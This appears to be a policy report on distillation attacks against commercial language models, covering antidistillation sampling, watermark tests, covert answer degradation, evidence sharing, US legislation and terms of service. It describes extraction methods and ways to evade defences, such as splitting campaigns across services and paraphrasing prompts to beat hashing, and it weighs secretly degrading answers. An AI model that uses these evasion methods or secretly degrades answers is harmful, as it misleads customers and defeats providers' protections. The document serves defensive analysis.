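1. Measure the proxy's error on the task and calculate the gradient, *g*, which is the direction in which small changes to the proxy's parameters would increase the error fastest.
2. Save a second copy of the proxy with its parameters moved slightly in that direction. This copy is a little worse at the task.
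3. Each time the teacher is about to produce a token, compare the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token. A token gets a positive score if it is more probable under the worse copy.
4. Add the score, multiplied by a strength setting, to the teacher's own preference for each token, and draw the next token from the result.

If *θ* stands for the proxy's parameters and *ε* for the small step in the second stage, the score for a possible next token *y* after the text *x* is

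$$\hat{\Delta}(y \mid x) = \frac{\log p_{\text{proxy}}(y \mid x;\, \theta + \varepsilon g) - \log p_{\text{proxy}}(y \mid x;\, \theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

and the teacher then draws the token with probability

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat{\Delta}(y \mid x)\right)$$

Here *τ* is the temperature, an ordinary setting for how random the model's choices are, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the strength setting *λ* is 0, the teacher writes normally.

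The third step compares the two copies as a shortcut for finding harmful tokens. Finding them directly, by training the proxy on each possible token and testing it again, would take tens of thousands of tests for every word the teacher writes. The comparison needs only two runs of the small proxy per token, and Savani and colleagues show that it gives the same ranking for very small training steps.

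Suppose the teacher is choosing among three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, at a temperature of 1. The first is harmless to a student and scores 0. The other two are harmful, and each gets a bonus of 1 after multiplication by *λ*, which raises its weight by a factor of about 2.7. The new probabilities are 36%, 56% and 8%. The teacher now usually picks the second token, which was already a reasonable choice, and still rarely picks the third. But a long solution contains hundreds of such choices, and enough second-best ones can lead the teacher to a wrong answer.

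Savani and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and two different 3-billion-parameter models as proxy and student. The teacher could still score 70% in maths while its traces left the student worse than if it hadn't trained on them. Making the teacher's choices more random did the same damage only when the teacher's score fell to 20%. The results also show that the proxy needn't be the same model as the student.

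Libon and colleagues put the trade-off at about a 40% loss of accuracy for the student and a 20% loss for the teacher. That is much better than planting errors, but few customers would accept a product that was 20% less accurate. Javaheri and colleagues think providers probably wouldn't deploy a method that caused even a 10% loss. The method is easier to defend if the provider applies it only to accounts it has good reason to suspect.

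### How capable a collector to plan for

Savani and colleagues assumed that the collector would ask each question once and train on whatever came back. Libon and colleagues argued in June 2026 that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies what the collector can do. They describe a collector in three parts:

- **Query budget.** This is the total number of requests the collector can send. It depends on money, usage limits and how many accounts the collector can keep open.
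- **Data budget.** This is the number of different prompts the collector has. Good prompts are expensive to write, so a collector may be able to afford 20,000 requests but have only 5,000 problems worth asking about.
- **Interface.** This covers what a customer can send, such as settings or a prefill, what the provider does to the answer before returning it, and what comes back, such as text, token probabilities or tool calls.

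A later test of antidistillation sampling used the same models and 5,231 school maths problems, but assumed a somewhat more capable collector. Some settings that had seemed to make the traces worthless no longer did. Under one set of assumptions the student lost about 40% of its accuracy, and under another only a few percent.

Libon and colleagues point out that honest customers who get a wrong answer will ask again, so a provider that degrades its answers has to allow more requests per person. Collectors can use the higher limit too. The paper also warns that a defence that only seems to work may be worse than none, because the provider may stop looking for a better one.

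In an October 2026 benchmark that also tested ways of detecting extraction, Liu and colleagues varied how the student was trained. They compared antidistillation sampling with two other defences, DOGe and trace rewriting. DOGe retrains part of the teacher so that its answers are harder to learn from. Trace rewriting has a model rewrite each answer before the provider releases it. The teacher had 72 billion parameters, the student had 7 billion, and each student trained on answers to 1,000 queries. The table shows average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

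| How the collector trained the student | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation of the answers | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| Imitation, with questions generated from templates and follow-ups | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Contrasting the teacher's answers with the student's own | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The largest loss was 3.5 points, and in two cases the student did slightly better with the defence than without it. Trace rewriting lowered the score every time, but by less than a point. These students may have learned little from 1,000 answers even without a defence, which would have left little for a defence to prevent. The benchmark also measured only the students, so it doesn't show how much each defence would have worsened the service for customers.

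Javaheri and colleagues found that antidistillation sampling, and trace summaries like those GPT, Claude and Gemini return, could look effective right after distillation but made little difference once the student model went through reinforcement learning. Their students had at most 3 billion parameters and learned only maths, so the result may not hold for a commercial model that works on long programming tasks. The warning is still important because Chinese developers also use reinforcement learning, and nearly every published test stops before that stage.

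Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data that collectors harvest from Claude by around 90% to 99%. If that is right, the effect is far bigger than any in the academic tests. But the figure measures how much data collectors took, not how much their student models learned from it. A 99% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have left 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. The figure also depends on Anthropic's ability to detect what collectors are still taking, and some collectors may have moved to another company's model.

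### What a watermark can prove

A watermark is meant to help a provider show afterwards that someone trained a model on its text, though it doesn't stop a student model from learning from that text. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding words determine a list of favoured tokens at each position, and the model chooses from that list slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the favoured tokens. Google has used a watermark called SynthID in Gemini's text since 2024, mainly so that people can identify AI-written material.

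A student that trains on enough watermarked text may pick up the same preference. Suppose the favoured list always contains a quarter of the vocabulary. In 1,000 tokens from an unrelated model, about 250 should be on the list. If a suspected student produces 300, the excess in standard deviations is

$$z = \frac{300 - 250}{\sqrt{1000 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}} \approx 3.7$$

If each token were an independent draw, a count this high would occur by chance less than once in 7,000 tries. Investigators usually report this probability as a p-value, and a smaller p-value is stronger evidence.

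Liu and colleagues tested a watermark of this type, called Radioactivity, on student models trained with and without watermarked answers. A good test should give small p-values only for the models trained with watermarked answers.

| How the collector trained the student | p-value without watermark | p-value with watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| Imitation, with generated questions | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
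| Contrasting answers | 0.028 | 0.177 |

The watermark made almost no difference to the first two students, and the third showed weaker signs of it after training on watermarked text. The p-value of 0.000000026 in the second row, or about one in 38 million, would sound conclusive to a judge, but that student had never seen the watermark. This is probably because tokens aren't independent draws. A student that repeats phrases also repeats any favoured tokens in them, so the count can rise for reasons unrelated to its training data. A provider should therefore compare a suspected student with similar models that never saw the watermark before relying on a p-value.

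Two other watermarks gave no consistent signal either. A real campaign could leave a much clearer trace, because the students in the benchmark trained on only 1,000 answers, while Alibaba allegedly collected 151 million exchanges. But when Liu and colleagues reworded or translated the answers before training, Radioactivity's signal weakened, although the students also resembled the teacher less.

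They also tested DuFFin, which needs no watermark and compares how a teacher and a suspected student answer the same questions. On 508 multiple-choice questions, the three students trained on the teacher's answers matched its answers 25%, 25% and 47% of the time. Four models that hadn't been trained on those answers matched them between 28% and 71% of the time. The 71% came from a model in the teacher's own Qwen family, so it is a poor example of an unrelated model. Even so, the test gave no sound basis for an accusation.

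Even a strong watermark would prove only that the student trained on marked text. It wouldn't show who collected the text or whether they had permission. The student's developer could have bought the text from a reseller, or found it in a dataset published by researchers or among the chatbot answers people post on websites. Someone could also imitate a watermark to frame another company, and Liu and colleagues cite research on forged evidence of this kind.

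A provider could get more useful evidence by giving each suspected account cluster its own watermark key. If a student model later showed only one cluster's watermark, that would help connect the accounts in the provider's logs to the finished model, though a reseller could still have sold the conversations on. The provider could gather this evidence without making anyone's answers wrong.

### Degrading answers without telling the customer

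In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American AI companies "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillation attempts so that collectors gain less. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the advice covers requests a provider has identified as malicious with high confidence, and that the provider wouldn't tell the user about the alteration. But the agencies want providers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators.

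Providers must keep this measure secret, because a collector that learns an account receives altered answers can discard them and open another account. If the collector doesn't know, it may spend weeks training on bad data. The collector may also come to distrust everything it has gathered from the provider, including the good answers.

Wang and colleagues also favour altering answers because a wrongly flagged customer can keep working with slightly worse answers, but not after a ban. They conclude that a provider can flag accounts more aggressively if it alters answers instead of closing accounts. This is reasonable if the change is small and nobody relies heavily on any one answer, for example when a shop uses a model to sort product reviews.

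A banned customer knows that something has happened and can appeal, ask for a refund or move to a competitor. A customer whose answers the provider secretly makes worse keeps paying full price and may act on those answers. If a nurse uses the model to check a dose, or an engineer uses it to check the code for a braking system, a subtle error is more dangerous than no answer, because they have no reason to look for it.

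More aggressive flagging would also affect more people. In one version of the earlier base-rate example, a provider that required two failed tests still flagged 14,963 legitimate accounts. If each asked 20 questions a day and the provider spoiled one answer in ten, these customers would receive about 30,000 spoiled answers a day in total. Few would complain, because they wouldn't know their answers had been spoiled, so the provider would have little chance of discovering its mistakes.

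Altered answers would also harm people who aren't the provider's customers, such as the students and programmers who share a reseller's accounts with collectors. If Anthropic had altered the answers that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly relayed, the altered versions would have reached people who thought they were using a Chinese model.

Serious collectors are also the most likely to notice altered answers. The agencies themselves say that Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect defensive countermeasures, while a small business that asks a model for tax advice has no such tools. The deception could therefore fail against the companies it targets and still mislead customers flagged by mistake.

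Telling researchers and evaluators about altered answers is a sensible safeguard, because they might otherwise publish results for a model that ordinary customers don't get. An evaluator testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack, for example, could receive degraded answers and wrongly conclude that the model is safe. But the provider has to know who these people are, and it may not recognize a doctoral student or an evaluator with an ordinary account. If the provider published a general notice that suspected accounts may get altered answers, such researchers would know about the practice but not whether it had affected their results.

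What the provider changes matters as much as whether it discloses the change. If it leaves out token probabilities or shortens a summary, everything the customer receives is still true. It can also refuse openly, as Anthropic does with its restrictions on cybersecurity questions to Fable, which reportedly frustrated a collector. Javaheri and colleagues approve of these restrictions because the danger in that field justifies the inconvenience. Deliberate errors are much harder to justify, and Jiang's results suggest that they don't work well, since wrong answers to 30% of prompts barely affected the student model's maths. Antidistillation sampling does more damage to a student in some tests, but it also makes the teacher's answers less accurate.

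On the public evidence, a provider should start by withholding information and watermarking text, and should not plant errors in anyone's answers. If it does want to degrade answers secretly, it should do so only when several independent kinds of evidence point to an extraction campaign, and never for questions about medicine or safety-critical systems. It could disclose this possibility in its terms of service without alerting any particular suspect. It should also record every altered answer and set a deadline for a person to ban or clear the account. If the account is cleared, the provider should give the customer a refund and a list of the altered answers, so that they can check any work that relied on them.

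## Sharing evidence and involving governments

A provider can ban accounts or alter answers only on its own service. When a campaign also uses cloud platforms or other companies' models, the provider sees only the activity on its own service.

Splitting a campaign also makes each part harder to detect. In Liu, Guo and Dong's tests, a detector caught about 94% of traffic samples when extraction made up a tenth of the queries, but only 59% when it made up a twentieth. If a collector divides a campaign evenly between two equally busy services, its share of the traffic on each could fall from a tenth to a twentieth. Assuming the two companies' detectors err independently, the chance that both miss the campaign in a given round of sampling would be about 17%, compared with 6% for a single service handling the whole campaign.

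### What each company can see

CNAS compares the companies and software that a request may pass through on its way to a model.

| Who handles the request | What it can see | Reason to report a campaign | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Nearly everything on its own API, but little on cloud platforms | Strong, because competitors gain from its work | Legal doubts about telling rivals |
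| A cloud platform | Nearly everything on its own service | Moderate, because it works closely with some developers | Privacy promises to customers |
| A commercial routing service | Which customer sent each request, and to which model | Weak, because it earns money from traffic | No duty to report |
| Routing software that the collector runs | Everything, but only the collector has access | None | The collector controls it |
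| A proxy reseller | Often the prompt, the customer and the network address | None | It makes its money by hiding customers |

Cloud platforms may be the biggest gap that American companies could close themselves. Amazon promises not to share customers' prompts and answers with a model's developer. That promise may be why a hospital or law firm uses Claude through Amazon, but it may also prevent Anthropic from seeing an extraction campaign. Amazon could look for the campaign itself, although CNAS notes that privacy commitments can also limit how Amazon uses the data internally. The evidence may be spread across several teams, and complicated contracts can leave it unclear whether the cloud company or the developer has to act.

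The promise still allows cooperation. Anthropic could send Amazon a suspicious prompt template, and Amazon could search its own records and close matching accounts without sharing anyone's prompts with Anthropic. This would work only if Amazon keeps searchable records and is willing to lose the revenue from those accounts. Distillation threatens cloud companies less than it threatens developers, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also host open models from the Chinese companies accused of it.

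When a Chinese developer sends a request through a routing service such as OpenRouter, the service knows which customer sent it, but to the company that runs the model it looks like any other OpenRouter request. CNAS wants to invite such services into the industry's sharing arrangements, because they depend on American models and so have some reason to help. That won't help identify a collector that runs free routing software such as LiteLLM on its own machines, because no outside company keeps the records.

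Proxy resellers may know the most about bulk extraction and have the least reason to share what they know. CNAS found that their software is concentrated on servers in Hong Kong and Singapore, and counted more than 50,000 sales by the leading reseller of Claude access. It also warns that some resellers' traffic crosses the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, which must cooperate with Chinese security services. Carriers normally can't read encrypted traffic, but resellers can often read the prompts they forward, so the resellers are the greater concern.

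### How companies share evidence now

The main channel for sharing evidence between providers is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. CNAS reported in June that the Forum had begun to help members exchange information about distillation, but that xAI, which makes Grok, was not a member. The September advisory lists Grok models among those that DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled, so xAI's absence could leave a gap in the shared evidence.

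Sharing even a little evidence can help. Suppose Anthropic finds 500 accounts that share a payment method and tells OpenAI, which finds 300 more. Both companies now know that the campaign is larger than it looked, and OpenAI's records may show a mistake by the operator that Anthropic's don't. Anthropic has said that observations from industry partners helped it attribute some of the February campaigns, but neither it nor the Forum has published how often members exchange indicators or how many campaigns they found that way.

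A provider can also report fraud to the FBI. CNAS thinks using false credentials may amount to wire fraud, and an FBI investigator can obtain bank and telephone records that a provider can't. Neither the bureau nor the providers appear to have published how many distillation cases they have discussed or whether any led to charges. Many resellers operate outside the United States, so CNAS wants the Justice Department to seek help from governments in the places where resellers cluster.

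Governments could also share information with AI companies. CNAS recommends that the NSA tell them who is behind particular accounts and reseller networks, mostly in unclassified form, because few people at these companies hold security clearances.

### Antitrust and privacy law

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, and their lawyers worry about exchanging lists of customers to investigate. Antitrust law forbids some agreements between competitors, including many agreements not to do business with someone. According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about what the law allows was limiting what the companies told each other about distillation.

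Just Security argues that a narrow exchange of technical indicators would probably survive the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But courts apply the rule case by case, and no company wants to be the test case. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information shouldn't raise antitrust concerns, because the information is technical and limited and doesn't reveal prices. The Law Reform Institute has asked both agencies for a similar statement on distillation, and CNAS supports the idea.

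The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also restricts when a provider may disclose its customers' communications and records, with stricter rules for what customers wrote than for their account details. A provider can generally give account records to another private company, but needs an exception to volunteer them to the government. One exception covers disclosures that protect the provider's own rights or property. Anthropic might rely on it to tell the FBI about a campaign against Claude, but it is less clear that Anthropic could disclose prompts to protect OpenAI. CNAS says it is unsettled how the act applies to sharing across an industry, and that official guidance could clarify the exceptions but not widen them.

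### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

A third law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (usually called CISA 2015, and separate from the agency CISA), could settle much of this. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and the government despite other laws, and protects them from antitrust claims when they do so.

It is unclear whether the act covers distillation. The act defines a threat in terms of harm to the security, confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, and excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service. An attempt to extract hidden reasoning through thousands of false accounts has a decent chance of qualifying, but a start-up's purchase of ordinary answers under its own name probably doesn't qualify. CNAS thinks distillation fits poorly because it abuses a commercial service without malware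 or a network intrusion.

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, is more hopeful. He told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need, but he would still like Congress to add definitions related to distillation attacks (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

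The act may not last. Its long-term authority ended in September 2025, and Congress has since kept it going through short extensions, with several lapses. The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). On 8 December, House lawmakers introduced a spending bill that would extend the act again (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026).

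Most of the resistance to renewal comes from Rand Paul, the outgoing chair of the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, who wants any long renewal to forbid officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and Matishak expects the committee to pass to Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored a ten-year extension. Industry groups are asking Congress to renew the law to 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Most AI companies are newcomers to this kind of sharing. Daniel told Roll Call that the uncertainty over renewal may have discouraged newcomers, although existing members still share much as before.

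In July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an antitrust exemption written for AI. Their amendment to the defence bill (full text in the Congressional Record, 2026) would let companies exchange information about AI security risks, and it explicitly covers "systematic querying or automated extraction designed to distill" a model's capabilities. Extraction would be covered only if it benefited a hostile country or created one of several serious dangers, such as help with weapons. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for security. The exemption wouldn't permit boycotts, and the amendment doesn't address the Stored Communications Act.

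### Sharing hashed prompts

CNAS proposes a way for companies to compare prompts without revealing them. Each company would run suspicious prompts through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, and put the codes in a shared database. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody can recover the text from the code. CNAS bases the proposal on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which online platforms share codes for terrorist images and videos so that other members can remove copies.

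Suppose Anthropic finds the same instruction in 5,000 suspicious requests and shares a code calculated from it. OpenAI calculates codes for its own traffic and finds a match in 3,000 requests. Both companies learn that the campaign probably uses both services, without either showing the other a customer's words.

The weakness is that even a tiny change to the text produces an unrelated code. A standard hash function called SHA-256 gives these results for a well-known test sentence with and without a full stop:

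| Text | First eight characters of the code |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb3 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25 |

Codes for whole prompts would miss most campaigns, including careless ones, because each prompt usually pairs the same instruction with a different problem. Companies could instead calculate codes for short runs of words. A 20-word instruction contains 16 overlapping runs of five words, and if the collector changes one word in the middle, 11 of them still match. But a full paraphrase could leave no matches, and any language model can write one in seconds. Anthropic has described a distillation prompt that arrived in many variations.

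CNAS mentions looking for similar codes as well as identical ones. Companies could do this with the lists of numbers that some detectors use to represent a query's meaning, but those numbers reveal much more about the query than a hash does. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues reconstructed short texts from such numbers, often word for word. A hash can also leak information, since anyone who guesses a prompt can calculate its hash and check whether it is in the database.

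Hashing would have worked well against Alibaba's summer campaign because every request carried the same instruction. If a collector rewords its prompts, companies would probably learn more by sharing account details, because changing those takes money or new identities.

### What the US government has done

| 2026 | Step | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | A House committee approves H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Apparently not passed by either chamber |
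| 23 April | The White House science office issues NSTM-4 | A statement of policy, with no penalties |
| 24 April | The State Department tells diplomats to warn other governments | Reportedly sent, with a formal message to Beijing |
| 13 July | Schiff and Banks file their antitrust exemption | Not law |
| 8 September | The NSA, CISA and FBI publish their advisory | Voluntary advice |
| October | Members of both parties propose federal guidance on distillation | Not law |

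In NSTM-4, Kratsios promised to tell American AI companies about foreign campaigns, including the tactics and actors involved, and to help the companies coordinate. He also promised to develop best practices with industry and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The think tank IAPS's memo *AI Distillation Attacks* calls for specific ways to hold offenders accountable and for a policy that links distillation to chip exports.

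The next day, the State Department instructed diplomats to warn their foreign counterparts about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security. Allied governments could matter a good deal, because American police can't shut down a reseller's servers in Singapore.

The September advisory named companies and tactics, which fulfilled part of Kratsios's promise. The NSA, CISA and FBI also asked model providers, cloud platforms and routing services to correlate what they see, and called for cooperation with allied nations. This is the right remedy for a campaign spread over several services, but an advisory can't change antitrust or privacy law. The bill proposed in October would have NIST write guidance on distillation and bring companies together (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). It could help smaller developers that have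 no threat analysts.

### H.R. 8283

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, or H.R. 8283. In the version introduced on 15 April, the State Department would have 180 days to identify which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from closed American models and who had supplied them with accounts. It would publish the extractors' names in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The Commerce Department would set up a confidential channel for companies to volunteer evidence. The bill would also allow, but not require, the president to freeze the property of those responsible.

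The bill defines an attack broadly. Extraction would count if the collector got around access controls, used false credentials, or merely broke terms that forbid training another model on the outputs. Officials could infer the collector's purpose from the volume and timing of the queries. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that otherwise likes the bill, objects that the definition relies too heavily on companies' terms of service.

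The definition of an "entity of concern" makes the problem worse, because it includes any foreign person, from any country, who attempts such an attack. A doctoral student in Toronto who trains a small model on Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms could in principle appear on the same list as Alibaba, while an American start-up that did the same on a larger scale could not, because it isn't foreign.

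Another provision would require officials to vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The vote would cover only extraction that took place after the first assessment, and it would be due 30 days after the deadline for that assessment. It could therefore cover very little extraction, and none of the 2026 campaigns. The committee later amended the bill, so the final wording of these provisions may differ.

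The committee approved the amended bill, H.R. 8283, by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) put its cost at $35 million up to 2031. In June, LegiPlex, another tracker, found no companion bill, and the Schiff-Banks amendment addresses different issues. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass the bill.

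Just Security suggested in spring that H.R. 8283 might become law as part of the annual defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported on 8 December, citing Bloomberg, that the House version includes three chip-export measures. H.R. 8283 is not one of them.

### Why trade rules may not reach an API

An American company generally needs a licence to export controlled goods, software or technology to a company on the Entity List. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October 2026, the US government had added nobody to the list over distillation.

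A listing might not achieve much. When a customer queries Claude, the model stays on a server and only text travels. CNAS says the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat cloud computing, or answers from a model's API, as controlled items. A provider would have to screen for listed companies, and might drop them to protect its reputation, but it might not break export law by answering their prompts. The companies Anthropic accuses also used false names or resellers, so a provider would have to identify them first.

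The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that CNAS asked Congress in June to pass, would give the department power over access through clouds and APIs. The department may already have gone further than CNAS described. In *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, Mills (2026) says a June letter required Anthropic to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. Mills presents this as a control on model weights, and such a control would not necessarily cover a customer who only receives answers.

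Sanctions could restrict services more directly. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president declare an emergency and forbid Americans from dealing with particular foreign companies. CNAS would start by freezing resellers' assets and banning American firms from selling AI services to the Chinese developers, then freeze the developers' assets too if the campaigns continued. Just Security would start with the Entity List and save a full asset freeze for later.

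The emergency powers act doesn't let the president restrict trade in "information or informational materials", and a sanctioned company might argue that this exemption covers a model's answers. But the Treasury has usually refused to apply it to material that doesn't exist when the customer orders it, as is the case for most of a model's answers.

So far the government has acted more firmly on chips. In November the Commerce Department restricted sales of American AI chips to outside data centres in countries under arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese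 AI model development* (2026). Chip controls work without proof of who sent a prompt, because a developer needs computing power to train on the answers it has collected.

### Objections to coordination

The companies that would share evidence also decide who may build on the best models. Their terms forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models, so a shared list of suspects could be used to keep new competitors out. Sharing would also spread mistakes. Suppose each of three providers independently has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging a particular research group. If they don't share flags, the group has an eight in a million chance of losing access to all three models. If each provider automatically bans everyone the others flag, the chance is 5.9%.

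The first of those figures is too low, because activity that looks suspicious to Anthropic will often look suspicious to Google too. But the comparison shows why providers should share indicators rather than verdicts. Each company should check its own records, make its own decision, and tell the company that sent a tip if the tip was wrong. Separate decisions would also be easier to defend against a charge of boycott.

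Sharing evidence also exposes customers who have done nothing wrong. Prompts can contain medical questions, business plans and passwords, and a proxy reseller's customers may be mixed up with a collector. CNAS would keep legitimate users' personal information out of any exchange, but this is hard because companies share evidence when they don't yet know who is legitimate. Involving the NSA increases the risk to customers, who have more to fear from an intelligence agency than from a rival chatbot company. Senator Paul's concern about officials pressuring social media companies could also apply if the government began telling AI providers which accounts to close.

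Sanctions would also hurt American businesses. Just Security warns that an asset freeze could affect payments, hosting and licences, and would raise hard questions for American companies whose products use Chinese open models. Cloud companies would have to check whether their customers have links to sanctioned firms or their affiliates.

A Fudan University commentary describes the American coordination as "a New Round of Technology Controls" and attributes it to unease about China's progress, especially in open models. Beijing has ways to retaliate. In 2025 it responded to American trade measures with export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for the magnets in cars and weapons, and a 2021 law lets it act against companies that help to carry out foreign sanctions. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so retaliation could hurt manufacturers and cloud companies even though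 the policy mainly protects AI developers.

Just Security argues that threatening sanctions may be more useful than imposing them, because the president could withhold them if the Chinese companies stopped their campaigns and made verifiable commitments. But no American company could verify such a commitment alone. If traffic to Claude from a suspected cluster stopped, Anthropic couldn't tell whether the collector had quit or moved to Gemini.

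## What terms of service can and cannot enforce

A provider can already act under its terms of service, the contract a customer accepts when opening an account, without waiting for governments to impose sanctions or pass new laws. These contracts have covered extraction for years. OpenAI (2023) banned "model extraction or stealing attacks" in the business terms it issued that August. The terms let a provider cut off a customer almost immediately, but the provider needs a court or an arbitrator to get money or to make a competitor stop using answers it has already collected.

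### What the contracts forbid

The table compares the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025). Google's resale rule comes from its general API terms, using a copy posted to the GNU mailing lists (2021).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing models | Customers can't use answers to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI, with two exceptions | Customers can't use the service to build a competing product or train a competing model without approval | Customers can't use the service to develop competing models |
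| Bulk collection | No extracting data except as the service permits; no getting around usage limits | No reverse engineering or duplicating the service | No extracting or replicating any part of the service, including the model |
| Resale | No reselling accounts or trading API keys | No resale without approval | No sublicensing, and no offering others a near-copy of the API |
| Ownership of answers | The customer owns them | The customer owns them, if it complies with the terms | Google doesn't claim them |

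ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that OpenAI's current agreement took effect in January 2026. It dates Google's current Gemini API terms to March 2026 and says they still forbid competing models. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which add rules for particular products, contain nothing on distillation, although OpenAI updated them two months after the US agencies' September advisory.

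Small differences in wording could decide a case. OpenAI restricts what customers do with answers, while Anthropic restricts the purpose for which they use the service. Suppose a retailer saves two years of Claude's replies to shoppers and then decides to train a competing chatbot on them. This would clearly breach terms worded like OpenAI's, but under Anthropic's the retailer could argue that it had used Claude only to answer shoppers.

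None of the three contracts defines "compete". OpenAI exempts models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as the customer doesn't distribute or sell them. It also lets customers use answers to fine-tune models through its own service. Google's general terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use and Prohibited Conduct*, are broader because they list using Google's AI-generated content to develop machine learning models as abuse, whether or not the models compete with Google's. A student who trained a spam filter on emails written by Gemini could break that rule.

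Consumer subscriptions have their own terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid customers to extract answers "automatically or programmatically". This rule makes a case against a collector who harvests answers through ChatGPT subscriptions much simpler, since OpenAI would only have to show that a program collected them. OpenAI couldn't sensibly put the same rule in its API contract, because the API is meant for software. An archived British version of Anthropic's consumer terms lists training any AI model among the competing uses it bans.

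Google's rules on resale have also changed. The May 2024 version of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbade customers from using Gemini to power another API, which is what most resellers do. The 2025 version omits that sentence, so Google would probably have to rely on its general API terms to act against resellers.

### What a provider can do without a court

Anthropic can suspend a business customer when it "reasonably believes" that the customer is training a competing model or reselling access. It doesn't have to prove this or warn the customer in advance, and the contract excludes Anthropic's liability for losses the suspension causes. Ending the contract for a breach is slower, because Anthropic has to give 30 days' notice and a chance to fix the breach, but the delay makes little difference if the customer is already suspended.

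OpenAI can also suspend a customer who violates its agreement. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice, but may act without it where necessary.

Anthropic's contract requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. A customer that refuses to explain why it sent 2 million similar prompts may therefore be in breach for the refusal itself. OpenAI normally deletes a business customer's prompts and answers within 30 days of the contract ending, but its 2025 agreement lets it keep those that broke the rules. After suspending a customer, OpenAI can also share related information as reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. This gives it a contractual basis for warning another provider, though antitrust law still applies.

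### An example: a foreign lab and a reseller

An invented case can illustrate what a provider could win in court. A Chinese AI lab pays a reseller in Singapore for 5 million answers from an American provider's model. The reseller opens 200 business accounts in the names of fake companies. It falsely claims start-up discounts and pays $150,000 for answers that would have cost $250,000 at list price. The lab fine-tunes its own model on the answers and releases it. The provider can prove what the reseller did, but its evidence against the lab is incomplete.

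### Breach of contract

The reseller accepted the provider's terms and broke them, and giving a false name doesn't release it from the contract. It is harder to enforce the terms against the lab, which never accepted them. If the reseller was acting as the lab's agent, the lab would be bound too. This argument might work against MiniMax if, as Anthropic alleges, it set up its own reseller through a shell company, but it wouldn't work against a lab that bought access from an independent business.

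The provider could instead accuse the lab of inducing the reseller to break its contract. It would have to show that the lab knew about the contract and either intended the breach or knew that one was almost certain. An AI company can't easily claim ignorance of these bans. The provider would still need evidence of the lab's dealings with the reseller, and most of that evidence would be in China or Singapore.

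A provider can extend a ban on building competing models to customers who buy access through authorised channels, as Anthropic (2024) did in its terms for customers who bought Claude through Google's cloud. But the ban doesn't bind someone who has no Anthropic account and downloads Claude's answers from a public dataset, because that person hasn't agreed to the terms.

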